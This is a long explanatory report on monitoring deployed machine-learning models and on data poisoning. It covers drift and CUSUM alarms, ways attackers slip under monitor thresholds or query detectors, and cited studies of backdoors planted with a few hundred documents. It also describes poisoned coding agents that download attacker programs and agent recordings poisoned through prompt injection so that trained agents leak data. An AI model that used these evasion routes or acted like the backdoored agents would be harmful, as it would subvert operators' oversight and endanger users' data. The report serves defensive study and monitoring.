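The reverse case, in which performance falls but the inputs look the same, is more dangerous. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), researchers gradually weakened the link between one feature and the correct answer in simulated data without changing the distribution of the inputs. The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Neither the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test nor the Jensen–Shannon divergence reliably detected the change. Malware writers could cause the same kind of failure by making new malicious programs look like the harmless ones that customers already send.

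### Estimating accuracy without labels

An operator can also try to estimate accuracy before the labels arrive. The simplest method is to average the model's confidence. If the filter is 97% confident on average, and its confidence matches how often it is right, then about 97% of its verdicts are correct.

Confidence is called calibrated when it matches reality in this way, and the raw confidence of neural networks usually isn't calibrated. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that it tends to be too high, often more so when some classes are much rarer than others. Their tool, MOVAL, therefore corrects the confidence separately for each class. This matters for malware because a correction based on all files together would mostly reflect the harmless ones.

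Another method, importance weighting, starts with old examples whose labels the operator knows. It gives more weight to the kinds of input that have become more common:

estimated error rate = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = q(xᵢ) / p(xᵢ)

For each old example xᵢ, eᵢ is 1 if the model got it wrong and 0 if it got it right. The weight wᵢ compares how common such inputs are now, q, with how common they were in the reference data, p. Suppose the filter is wrong on 1% of documents and 4% of programs. If the reference data was 80% documents and 20% programs, its overall error rate was 1.6%. If this week's files are half documents and half programs, the estimated error rate rises to 2.5%.

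*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this method and several others. Most assume that the mix of inputs has changed but the right answer for any given input has not. An attacker can break the assumption behind each of them:

| Method | What it assumes | How an attack could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence after calibration | Confidence still matches the chance of being right | Adversarial examples can produce confident mistakes |
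| Importance weighting | Each kind of input still has the same right answer | New malware can resemble harmless programs |
| A second model trained to predict accuracy | The real change resembles one that the developers simulated | The attacker can use a method that nobody simulated |
| Optimal transport, which matches old inputs to similar new ones | The change altered the inputs but not their labels | A file that resembles an old harmless one may be malicious |

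The first weakness can be severe. The network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked gave its wrong answers such high confidence that its average confidence would have suggested it was working very well. Label-free estimates are useful for ordinary drift but poor evidence that no attack is under way.

### The cumulative-sum alarm

Once labels arrive, the operator can track the error rate itself. Checking each day separately wastes information, because ten slightly bad days in a row are more suspicious than one. The cumulative-sum alarm (CUSUM) adds up the excess errors over time:

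Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − k), with an alarm when Sₜ > h

Here xₜ is the error rate on day t, μ₀ is the normal rate, k is the excess over μ₀ that the operator tolerates each day, and h is the alarm threshold. The sum starts at zero and can't go below it, so a long run of good days doesn't delay detection of a later problem.

For example, a filter might have a normal daily error rate of 2%, an allowance of 0.5 percentage points and an alarm threshold of 4 points. If the error rate rises to 3%, the running sum grows by 3 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5 points a day on average. It equals the threshold on day 8 and exceeds it on day 9, at 4.5 points, which raises the alarm. If the error rate rose to 5% instead, the alarm would come on day 2. If the labels take three weeks to arrive, the alarm for a rise to 3% comes about a month after the problem began.

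The operator can make the alarm sound sooner by lowering k and h. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) gives common settings of half a standard deviation for k and four standard deviations for h. With 1,000 labelled files a day and a 2% error rate, the standard deviation is about 0.44 percentage points. If the error rate then rose to 3%, the alarm would sound on day 3 on average with these settings.

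A faster alarm also produces more false alarms. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of models that predict patients' risk of disease, measured this trade-off by adding artificial shifts to 48 simulated runs at each threshold:

| Threshold in standard deviations | Shifts detected, out of 48 | Average delay, in batches of data | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 | 1.46 | 59 |
| 6 | 40 | 2.50 | 27 |
| 8 | 38 | 2.87 | 11 |

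Doubling the threshold removed more than four-fifths of the false alarms but only three detections. Even the most sensitive setting missed seven shifts, and the average delays exclude missed shifts.

A variant tracks whether predicted probabilities still match outcomes. If the filter gives each of 100 files a 10% chance of being malicious, about ten should turn out to be malicious. The method in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) adds up departures from this pattern. It needs only the predictions and outcomes, so a company could use it on a model bought from a supplier without access to the model's internals.

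An attacker who knows the settings can stay below the allowance. In the example above, an error rate of 2.4% would never raise the alarm if there were no random variation, although it means 400 extra mistakes in every 100,000 files.

A backdoor can be far rarer than that. If the trigger appears in one request in a million, the backdoor adds at most 0.0001 percentage points to the error rate. The allowance is 5,000 times larger, so the backdoor never sets off the alarm. Lowering the allowance wouldn't help, because random daily variation is also thousands of times larger than the backdoor's effect. If analysts label 1,000 random requests a day, they will wait 1,000 days on average to see one that contains the trigger.

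### Testing the monitor with known attacks

When a monitor raises no alarms, there may be no attacks, or the monitor may be broken. Adversarial testing helps the operator tell which is true. The operator sends known attacks through the live system, or a close copy of it, and measures how many the monitor catches and how quickly.

Suppose the software company sends 200 known prompt injections to its assistant and the monitor flags 180. The detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 93%. The company should also record how long each warning takes to reach a person, because a warning the next morning is too late if the assistant has already emailed out a customer's data. Since a monitor that flagged everything would catch all 200 attacks, the company also needs to measure the false alarm rate on a large sample of ordinary conversations.

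Zamzmi and colleagues, most of them at the US Food and Drug Administration, used this approach to compare two alarms for medical images. They simulated a clinic that received 100 body scans a day for 60 days. Up to 1% of the scans showed the body from the wrong angle for the model in the first month, and 3% to 5% did in the second. The cumulative-sum alarm responded two days after the change. A simpler chart, which raised an alarm when a day's average was more than three standard deviations from normal, did not respond until day 37, and then stopped. The simpler chart worked well on single images, but averaging a day's images hid the few unusual ones.

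The size of the planted change matters as much as its type. A monitor that detects a 3% error rate in images may still miss an attacker who alters one in ten thousand, so the operator should repeat the test with fewer and fewer attacks until the monitor no longer detects them. The 90% detection rate applies only to attacks similar to the 200 in the test. The operator has to label the planted attacks securely and remove them from the performance statistics and from any data kept for retraining. Planted samples can also test the filters on training data.

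Findings from monitoring live use can also improve the tests before the next release, as Rao and colleagues describe. If the assistant's monitor flags an email with hidden instructions, an analyst first confirms that it is an attack and removes any private information. The testers can then add the email and variants of it to their stored attacks.

If the new tests come only from warnings, however, they will miss the same attacks the monitor misses. Analysts therefore also need to check a random sample of conversations that raised no warning. This check can easily miss rare attacks. If analysts find none in 500 conversations, up to 0.6% of the unflagged conversations, or about 6,000 in a million, could still contain one.

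### Watching for attack attempts

Some monitors look for attacks in progress instead of waiting for errors. An attacker without access to the model's parameters can't use gradient methods. One alternative is to repeatedly submit slightly changed versions of an input, keeping the changes that bring the model closer to a mistake. This can take many queries, most of them nearly identical.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner's *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed looking for this pattern. Their detector uses a neural network to turn each query into a list of numbers, so that similar queries get similar lists. It compares each new list with the stored ones and raises an alarm if too many are close. The best attacks at the time were easy to detect, but the researchers also proposed new attacks designed to evade the detector.

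*Blacklight* (2020), which proposed a more efficient detector, pointed out that the original detector cleared its memory after each detection because comparing queries took so much computation. The original therefore caught only a small share of the queries in an attack, and a persistent attacker with several accounts could continue.

Query detectors have had mixed results in protecting malware filters. In the experiments for *MalProtect* (2023), an attack that used repeated queries evaded filters without a detector more than 70% of the time on average. With earlier detectors added, it still succeeded more than 60% of the time in most cases. With MalProtect, the paper's own detector, it succeeded at most about 18% of the time.

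Every such detector needs a threshold for how similar two queries must be to count as suspicious. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, showed mathematically that this creates a trade-off between detections and false alarms, and noted that developers usually set the threshold by hand. A low similarity threshold would flag a software developer who submits a new build of the same program every hour, while a high one would miss an attacker who changes each file a little more. For language models, *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) reports that detectors that group similar queries don't stop an attacker who keeps trying.

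The clearest evidence from a deployed system concerns distillation rather than data poisoning. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns in which Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A single prompt might look like an ordinary request for data analysis. The pattern became clear only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts.

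Anthropic also used payment methods, timing and technical details of the requests to link accounts, and detected one campaign while it was still running. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so a limit on each account might have caught little. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its requests with those of unrelated customers to make detection harder. Anthropic gives no detection rate, and it can't count campaigns it never noticed.

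Query detectors also miss attackers who don't need to experiment on the live model. A malware writer can develop an attack using another filter and send the live model only the finished file. Someone who has planted a backdoor already knows the trigger and needs to send it only once.

### False alarms in practice

Even a monitor with good detection and false alarm rates can overwhelm the people who read its warnings. Suppose the assistant handles a million requests a day, 100 of them attacks, and the monitor flags 90% of attacks and 0.1% of harmless requests. The monitor will raise about 90 correct warnings and 1,000 false ones a day. If the staff can investigate 200 warnings a day and choose them at random, they will find about 17 attacks.

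False alarms were the most common complaint about running deployed models among the machine-learning engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022). Engineers responded by silencing alerts, so they could miss real drops in performance. Some teams dreaded their turn on call. One company built another model to reduce the number of alerts. With it, engineers could see that a particular alert had gone off about 1,000 times and that staff had ignored it 45% of the time.

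More recent studies suggest the problem remains. In a survey of 91 practitioners for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), respondents said that alert thresholds were hard to set and that monitoring added to their workload and caused alert fatigue. A literature review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), still lists the balance between sensitivity and false alarms as an open problem. It also calls for better ways to combine alerts that come from the same failure, so that one broken data feed doesn't set off dozens of warnings.

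Operators can reduce the load by ranking warnings by potential harm, so that a possible leak of customer data comes before a change in average prompt length. Operators also need to decide in advance who will respond and how. One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe said the plan is often unclear once a monitor detects an anomaly.

### Telling an attack from ordinary change

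An alarm shows that something has changed, but not why. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, notes that drift tests often can't distinguish a fault in the operator's own software from a change in the outside world. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) finds the same problem with malicious changes. Existing detectors measure how much the data has changed without examining its content, so an attacker can create a false change that looks like ordinary drift, which could trick the operator into retraining on poisoned data.

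Better statistics of the same kind won't distinguish attacks from ordinary drift. Suppose that one in fifty large shifts comes from an attack, and that attacks and drift are equally likely to set off the alarm. After an alarm, the chance of an attack is still one in fifty. To change these odds, the operator needs evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other. The comparison also assumes that nobody has poisoned the monitor's reference data.

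*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest et al., 2025) proposes a way to narrow the search for the cause of a shift. Engineers map how the system's data, software and surroundings affect one another, then calculate how much each part contributed to the shift. This points them to the right part of the system, but they may still have to investigate by hand. For example, if a change in user activity explains most of the shift, the cause could be a failed data-processing job, a change in the software's logic or a real change in how people use the system.

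Stored versions of the model can help with that investigation, because the antivirus company can run last week's checkpoint on this week's labelled files. If both versions miss the same files, the inputs have probably changed. If only the new version misses them, the latest round of training probably changed the model, and a test on the trusted reference set may confirm this. Neither result proves an attack, because labelling errors can damage a model too. The analysts then have to find out which training files caused the change, who sent them, and who labelled them.

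## How does poison get into training data, and how little is enough?

Analysts who suspect a training file have to work out how it got there. For the malware filter this is fairly simple, because the files come directly from the people who submit them. The assistant's data is harder to trace because it includes web pages that somebody else collected, datasets and models from public repositories, conversations with users, and sometimes recordings of other AI systems at work. Outsiders can add poison to any of these sources.

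### Web pages and comment sections

Some training datasets contain only a list of web addresses, so each developer who uses the dataset has to download the contents. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that the contents may have changed since the dataset's creator compiled the list. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying for them, and an attacker who buys an expired domain controls what its listed addresses deliver. Carlini and colleagues called this attack split-view poisoning because the creator and the developer see different content at the same address.

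*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M at about $60. LAION-400M is a list of roughly 400 million captioned pictures, so 0.01% is about 40,000 pictures. A cryptographic hash of each original file would reveal that a picture had been replaced, provided that whoever compiled the list recorded the hashes and the developer checks them.

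Carlini and colleagues also described frontrunning poisoning, which doesn't require control of a website. Developers often train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia. The official snapshot procedure copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can time a malicious edit to be copied before editors reverse it.

Wikipedia is only a small part of what current models read. It makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open collection of training text, according to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They studied the comment sections of ordinary websites, where strangers can add text to pages that they don't own. To avoid harming real sites, they worked with saved pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They replaced existing comments with invented ones and ran the pages through the open tools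 that prepared Dolma 3. They then estimated the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page would reach the training data:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13% of attempts would therefore succeed. The filters remove most pages, but they test for general quality and language, not poison. Pages with invented comments passed 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with their original comments.

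The estimate could be too high, because some websites block automated comments in ways that a saved page doesn't show. It could also be too low for an attacker who tries only pages with comment sections, since about 4% of those attempts would succeed. Other developers' filters may give different results. Online adverts also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but they proved unusable for poisoning because their contents don't appear in the plain text that developers extract from crawled pages.

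### The 250-document result

Whether a 0.13% chance is worth an attacker's time depends on how many poisoned documents the attack needs. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. If so, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training language models from scratch. Their poisoned documents taught the models a simple backdoor, which was to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each learned from about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently.

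The team also trained the two smallest models on half as much text and on twice as much, which made eight combinations of model and dataset size. For each combination, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, and they trained every version three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The researchers tested a model by having it continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so gibberish scores very high. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, which meant the text was noticeably damaged.

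With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, and the increase in perplexity exceeded 200. With 100 documents, the researchers saw no successful attack. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, a tiny share of the training text:

| Model size | Training text at the standard ratio | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
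| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion parameters | 40 billion tokens | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion parameters | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |

If the attack's success had depended on the percentage of training data that was poisoned, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents to match the smallest model's 0.0035%. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the additional clean text they are trained on.

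The researchers found the same pattern with a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Phrases that resembled the trigger rarely set off the backdoor, so a tester who came close to guessing the trigger would probably have noticed nothing.

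These results make the web routes look more practical. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which is about 0.27% of an earlier version of Dolma. That is roughly 1,700 times the share that 250 documents made up of the largest model's training text.

Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker posting in comment sections, with a success rate of 0.13%, would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Automated posting makes this feasible. But their invented comments averaged only 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. At that length, 250 comments would contain about 3% as much poisoned text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, and nobody has shown that so little text can plant the same backdoor.

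### What survives further training

Most attackers would want a backdoor that does something more useful than make a model write gibberish after a secret phrase. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without first training the model to be an assistant. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive that training, and they left open whether more complex behaviour would need more poison. Leading models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters, so applying the 250-document figure to them is an extrapolation.

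Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues trained the language-switching model for at least 1,700 more steps without poison, the attack's success rate fell slowly from almost 100%. The speed of the decline depended on how they had originally mixed the poisoned and clean data, but they compared only three mixtures, too few to explain the difference.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a more dangerous backdoor through the whole training process in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. When the trigger appeared, the backdoored agent was supposed to type a command to download and run a program from the attacker's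 website.

The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on that company's computers. They gave the finished agents about 1,000 test prompts for each trigger and tried every prompt 32 times. The table shows the share of prompts on which the attack worked at least once:

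| Model size | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The success rate for a single attempt is lower. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the table's figure means it could average anywhere from about 8% to 92.7%. Measuring success over 32 attempts makes sense for an agent that encounters the trigger many times a day, since the attacker needs only one success.

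Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. After pre-training, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. Models trained without poison never produced the command, so the poison must have caused it.

The backdoor also rarely worked right after pre-training, when the models had not yet learned the format of conversations with an agent. After the first round of clean fine-tuning, the attack success rate reached 92.0% for the largest model with the file-path trigger, and two further rounds left it almost unchanged. The software company could therefore test a downloaded base model, find very little, and then make the backdoor effective by fine-tuning the model on its own clean conversations, so it needs to test again after fine-tuning.

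This experiment used about 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than Souly and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the text, with the rare-string trigger. The largest model produced the command at least once on 1.4% of prompts. That result comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison gave only 0.8%, so chance clearly played a large part.

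Because these documents were short, 2,500 of them contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Yet the 250 documents planted a reliable gibberish backdoor, while the 2,500 planted a very unreliable command backdoor. The models, triggers and training also differed, but the comparison suggests that an attacker needs more poison for more complicated behaviour.

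Some poisoning attacks try to shift a model's general preferences instead of planting a backdoor. Graf and colleagues tried to make models favor Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to the attacker's preferred answer than to the same answer with the company names swapped.

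In the largest model, this figure rose from 52.5% to 71.5% when poison made up 0.1% of the training text, and to 63.7% when it made up only 0.001%. But after clean fine-tuning, the poisoned models scored 54.0% and 53.6%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model. The larger models also lost more of the preference than the smaller ones, whereas in Hu and colleagues' experiment the backdoor became stronger as model size increased.

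The difference may arise because clean fine-tuning data never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to change the triggered response. A general preference affects ordinary conversation, which fine-tuning changes directly. Fine-tuning may therefore remove much of a poisoned preference but almost none of a triggered response, so an operator can't rely on it to remove poison.

### Downloaded datasets and models

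An attacker can publish a poisoned dataset or finished model for developers to download, without needing to get past a web crawler. Developers often download these to save the cost of pre-training.

A poisoned download may be as small as an adapter, an add-on file that specialises an existing model for a particular task. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) examined adapters for a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on datasets containing between 3 and 50 poisoned examples. Implanting a backdoor took fewer poisoned examples with this model than with one of 1.5 billion parameters, and the adapters still performed well on their normal task. Near the threshold for a working backdoor, success depended partly on which examples the attacker chose, so there was no exact number below which an adapter was safe.

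A backdoor in a downloaded model may respond to a type of input instead of a trigger phrase. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a demonstration by the security company AISLE, describes models trained to repair security flaws in software. On most projects the models only fixed the flaw, but on code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they also added a line that printed a harmless message. The trigger was the kernel's file paths and coding style, so a search of the training data for a suspicious word would find nothing. A test on other operating systems' code would also miss the backdoor, because the developer had trained the models not to add the line there.

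In November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers warned about the same route in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can let an attacker run code through a coding agent. Such an agent already has permission to edit files and run commands, so a backdoor in it can do more immediate harm than one in a chatbot that only writes text.

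### Users and recorded agent sessions

The software company's own fine-tuning data is much smaller than a web crawl, so a few bad conversations make up a larger share of it. Adding clean conversations would reduce that share but might not make the bad ones less effective.

Souly and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests, while including examples that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They found the same when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. If the software company collects ten times as many conversations, it may give an attacker ten times as many chances to contribute.

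Users can influence a model through ratings as well as text. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Rando and Tramèr planted a backdoor in a model by poisoning the human preferences used to train it. They also cite work by Wan and colleagues, who needed only 100 poisoned examples to make a model treat chosen phrases as negative. Neither experiment shows how easily an ordinary user could get that much poison into a company's training data. That depends on how the company selects conversations and whether one person can use many accounts without being detected.

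Developers of AI agents have another source of data. They let a capable agent, the teacher, carry out tasks on websites or with software tools, record what it does, and train a cheaper agent on the recordings. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested three ways of attacking this process:

- The attacker supplies recordings that already contain malicious actions.
- The attacker publishes a backdoored base model, which the developer then fine-tunes on clean recordings.
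- The attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output. The teacher obeys them, and its mistake becomes part of the training data.

The last route, environment poisoning, begins as an indirect prompt injection, so the attacker doesn't need access to the dataset. Such an attack normally affects one session, but if the developer records that session and trains on it, the new agent may learn to repeat the malicious action whenever the trigger appears.

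Boisvert and colleagues tested the attacks on two standard sets of agent tasks, one using customer service tools and the other using ordinary websites. In the environment-poisoning tests, the teacher produced 200 poisoned examples among about 4,000 for the first set, and 1,242 among about 54,000 for the second. An attack counted as successful only if the trained agent sent sensitive data to the attacker's address. All three routes worked, and a small number of poisoned recordings was enough to make an agent leak confidential information more than 80% of the time. Several existing safeguards failed to prevent the leaks.

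These agents had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and poison made up 5% and 2.3% of the recordings, far more than in the pre-training experiments and perhaps enough for a careful developer to notice. Still, the experiment gives operators a practical reason to keep sessions that their live monitor flags as prompt injections out of the next training set. Unflagged injections will still get through, because if a teacher doesn't detect a hidden instruction, the resulting record may look like normal work.

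### Attempts outside the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can train the same model with and without poison and compare the two. Outsiders who claim to have poisoned a commercial model can't do this, so their claims are much harder to check.

Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, openly aims to damage AI systems. In *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, Landymore (2026) reports that it offers website owners links they can hide in their pages, which lead crawlers to a nearly endless supply of poisoned data. Someone involved told The Register that the data is code with logic errors and other bugs, and that the project's members work for major American AI companies. Landymore reports no damage to any model and says it is unclear how many websites will take part or whether AI companies can easily filter out the data.

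The Reddit community r/poisonai has had a more visible result. Its members post absurd false stories in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. By August 2026, seven months after its creation, the community had 46,000 followers, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the community because the posts were clearly satire.

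In June 2026, AI summaries on the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated one of these stories, the false claim that President Donald Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, attributes the error partly to the coordinated posts and partly to the AI's poor handling of several sources.

The incident probably did not involve training data, though it is often described as poisoning. The story gave 7 June as the date of Trump's death, and the summaries were repeating it by 25 June. Dellinger's list of the models behind DuckDuckGo's AI tools includes Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, both released in 2025, so those models can't have learned the story in training. More likely, the search tool found the posts and passed them to a model, which summarised them as fact.

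If the false text comes from a search, the operator can block the source and the next answer will improve. If the model learned the text in training, the operator may have to retrain the model as well as remove the poison from the data. To show that the Reddit posts had poisoned a model, a tester would need to get the model to produce the false story with web search switched off, and then check that a version trained before the posts appeared didn't produce it.

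## How do data scans find poisoned examples?

Operators run data scans to catch poison before it reaches the model. A scan may look for examples that harm the model, seem out of place, or resemble known poison. Its value depends partly on how easily an attacker can replace the poison it catches.

### How accurate a scan has to be

Suppose that an attacker needs 250 poisoned documents to reach the model, the number that was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments. If the scan's detection rate is d, the attacker has to plant N documents:

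N = 250 / (1 − d)

If a scan catches 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through would have to insert 25,000. At a detection rate of 99.9%, the attacker would have to insert 250,000, which is still only 0.025% of a training set of a billion documents. Counting documents is safer than counting tokens here because sources differ on the length of a poisoned document. Banerjee and Aarne assume 1,150 tokens per document in a similar calculation, fewer than in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

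A good scan still makes some attacks much harder. Graf and colleagues' estimate implies that an attacker would have to try 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned web comments past the ordinary filters. If a scan caught 99% of the poisoned comments that passed those filters, the attacker would have to try about 19 million pages to place the same number.

The formula assumes that detections are independent, so that one poisoned document's chance of escaping doesn't depend on whether the others are caught. But documents from one attacker often resemble one another, so a scan may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. An attacker who finds a wording that the scan always misses needs only 250 documents. Similarly, two scans that each catch 90% of poisoned documents will together catch 99% if their misses are independent, but only 90% if they miss the same documents.

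False alarms limit how strict a scan can be. A scan of a billion documents with a false alarm rate of 0.1% discards a million good ones. If the data contains 250,000 poisoned documents and the scan catches 99.9% of them, about one in five of the documents it flags will be poisoned. If the data contains only 250, about one in 4,000 will be, and the million flagged documents are too many for analysts to check by hand.

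An operator can estimate the detection rate by planting known poison in a copy of the data. If the scan catches 990 of 1,000 planted documents, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 98.2% to 99.5%. At those rates, the attacker would need about 14,000 to 50,000 documents, provided the real poison resembles the planted kind.

### Rejecting examples that make the model worse

One early scan, Reject On Negative Impact, directly measures how much a new training email harms a spam filter. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed it in 2008 in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, as a defence against their own attacks. The operator trains the filter with and without the new email, compares the two versions on emails with known labels, and rejects the new email if it makes the results much worse.

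Nelson and colleagues tested the method with only 20 training emails and 50 test emails, and repeated the test five times. Adding one email can noticeably change a filter trained on 20 others, but the effect would be hard to measure in a filter trained on 10,000.

The method substantially reduced the damage from a dictionary attack in which each spam email contained up to 98,568 English words. When attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained about seven times as many words as all the original emails combined, so a simple length check might also have caught them.

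But the operator can detect harm only with test examples that the poison affects. For example, an attacker may want to block a bid that a rival will email next month, which today's test emails don't include. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) make the same objection for backdoors, because the operator has no examples that contain the trigger. They also consider the repeated training impractical for large neural networks. The antivirus company would need 100,000 extra training runs a week to test every file separately.

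### Looking for outliers

An operator can run an outlier test without knowing what harm the poison does. In a simple version, they average all the examples with one label, measure how far each example is from that average, and discard the farthest. For text, they can count words and look for any that are much more common than in ordinary data. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of word count on a dataset whose trigger was the invented word "BadMagick". The count flagged every poisoned example and no clean ones.

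These tests work best when the operator has clean data to define what is normal. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) calculates approximate upper limits on the damage a broad family of attacks could do after a defender removes outliers. Chen and colleagues point out that this approach is much less effective without a trusted dataset, and that attackers can do even more damage if they control at least 30% of the data.

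Attackers can also make their poisoned examples less unusual. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) studies this for regression models, which predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan, instead of a class. The paper's attack balances increasing the model's error against keeping the poisoned points close to the clean ones. Each stealthy point does less damage, but the attacker can compensate by adding more of them.

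They tested the attack on four datasets, covering loans, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of household appliances. The attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence. One of the defences, TRIM, repeatedly fits the model to the points with the smallest errors and ignores the rest. Another, SEVER, looks for outliers in how strongly each point pulls on the model's parameters. The researchers measured how much each defence helped:

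gain = 100% × (error without the defence − error with it) / error without the defence

A defence that raises the error from 0.20 to 0.25 has a gain of −25%. Most defences had a negative gain against the stealthiest attacks, so using no defence would have been better. They had discarded useful clean points and kept the poison. They generally did even worse when the researchers attacked neural networks instead of simple linear models.

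TRIM relies on poisoned points having larger errors than clean ones. With enough poison, the model shifts so far towards the poisoned points that the clean points start to look like the outliers. In one artificial example, TRIM began to fail when poison made up about 24% of the data, even though it was given the exact number of poisoned points.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a different test, BayesClean, which calculates a range of plausible values for each prediction and rejects points outside it. Poison that conflicts with the clean data increases the model's uncertainty, which widens the range. The operator doesn't have to guess how much of the data is poisoned. BayesClean was about as good as the other defences against small amounts of obvious poison, and better than most once poison exceeded 20% to 30% of the data. Few outsiders could supply that much of a web crawl, but the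 researchers argue that an attacker could poison that much of a factory's data if many sensors of the same type share a security flaw.

A defence called DUTI looks for the training points that most influence errors on a small trusted set. It also did well on three of the four datasets but did poorly on house prices, so using a trusted set doesn't guarantee good results either.

### Looking inside the trained network

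Unusual examples are harder to recognise in images, because ordinary photographs differ greatly from one another. Many scans therefore examine how a neural network represents each example. As an input passes through the network, every layer turns it into a new list of numbers, called activations. Suppose an attacker has put a sticker on pictures of stop signs and labelled them as speed limit signs. The network may learn to classify both these pictures and real speed limit signs as speed limit signs, but it does so in different ways, and the activations can reveal the difference.

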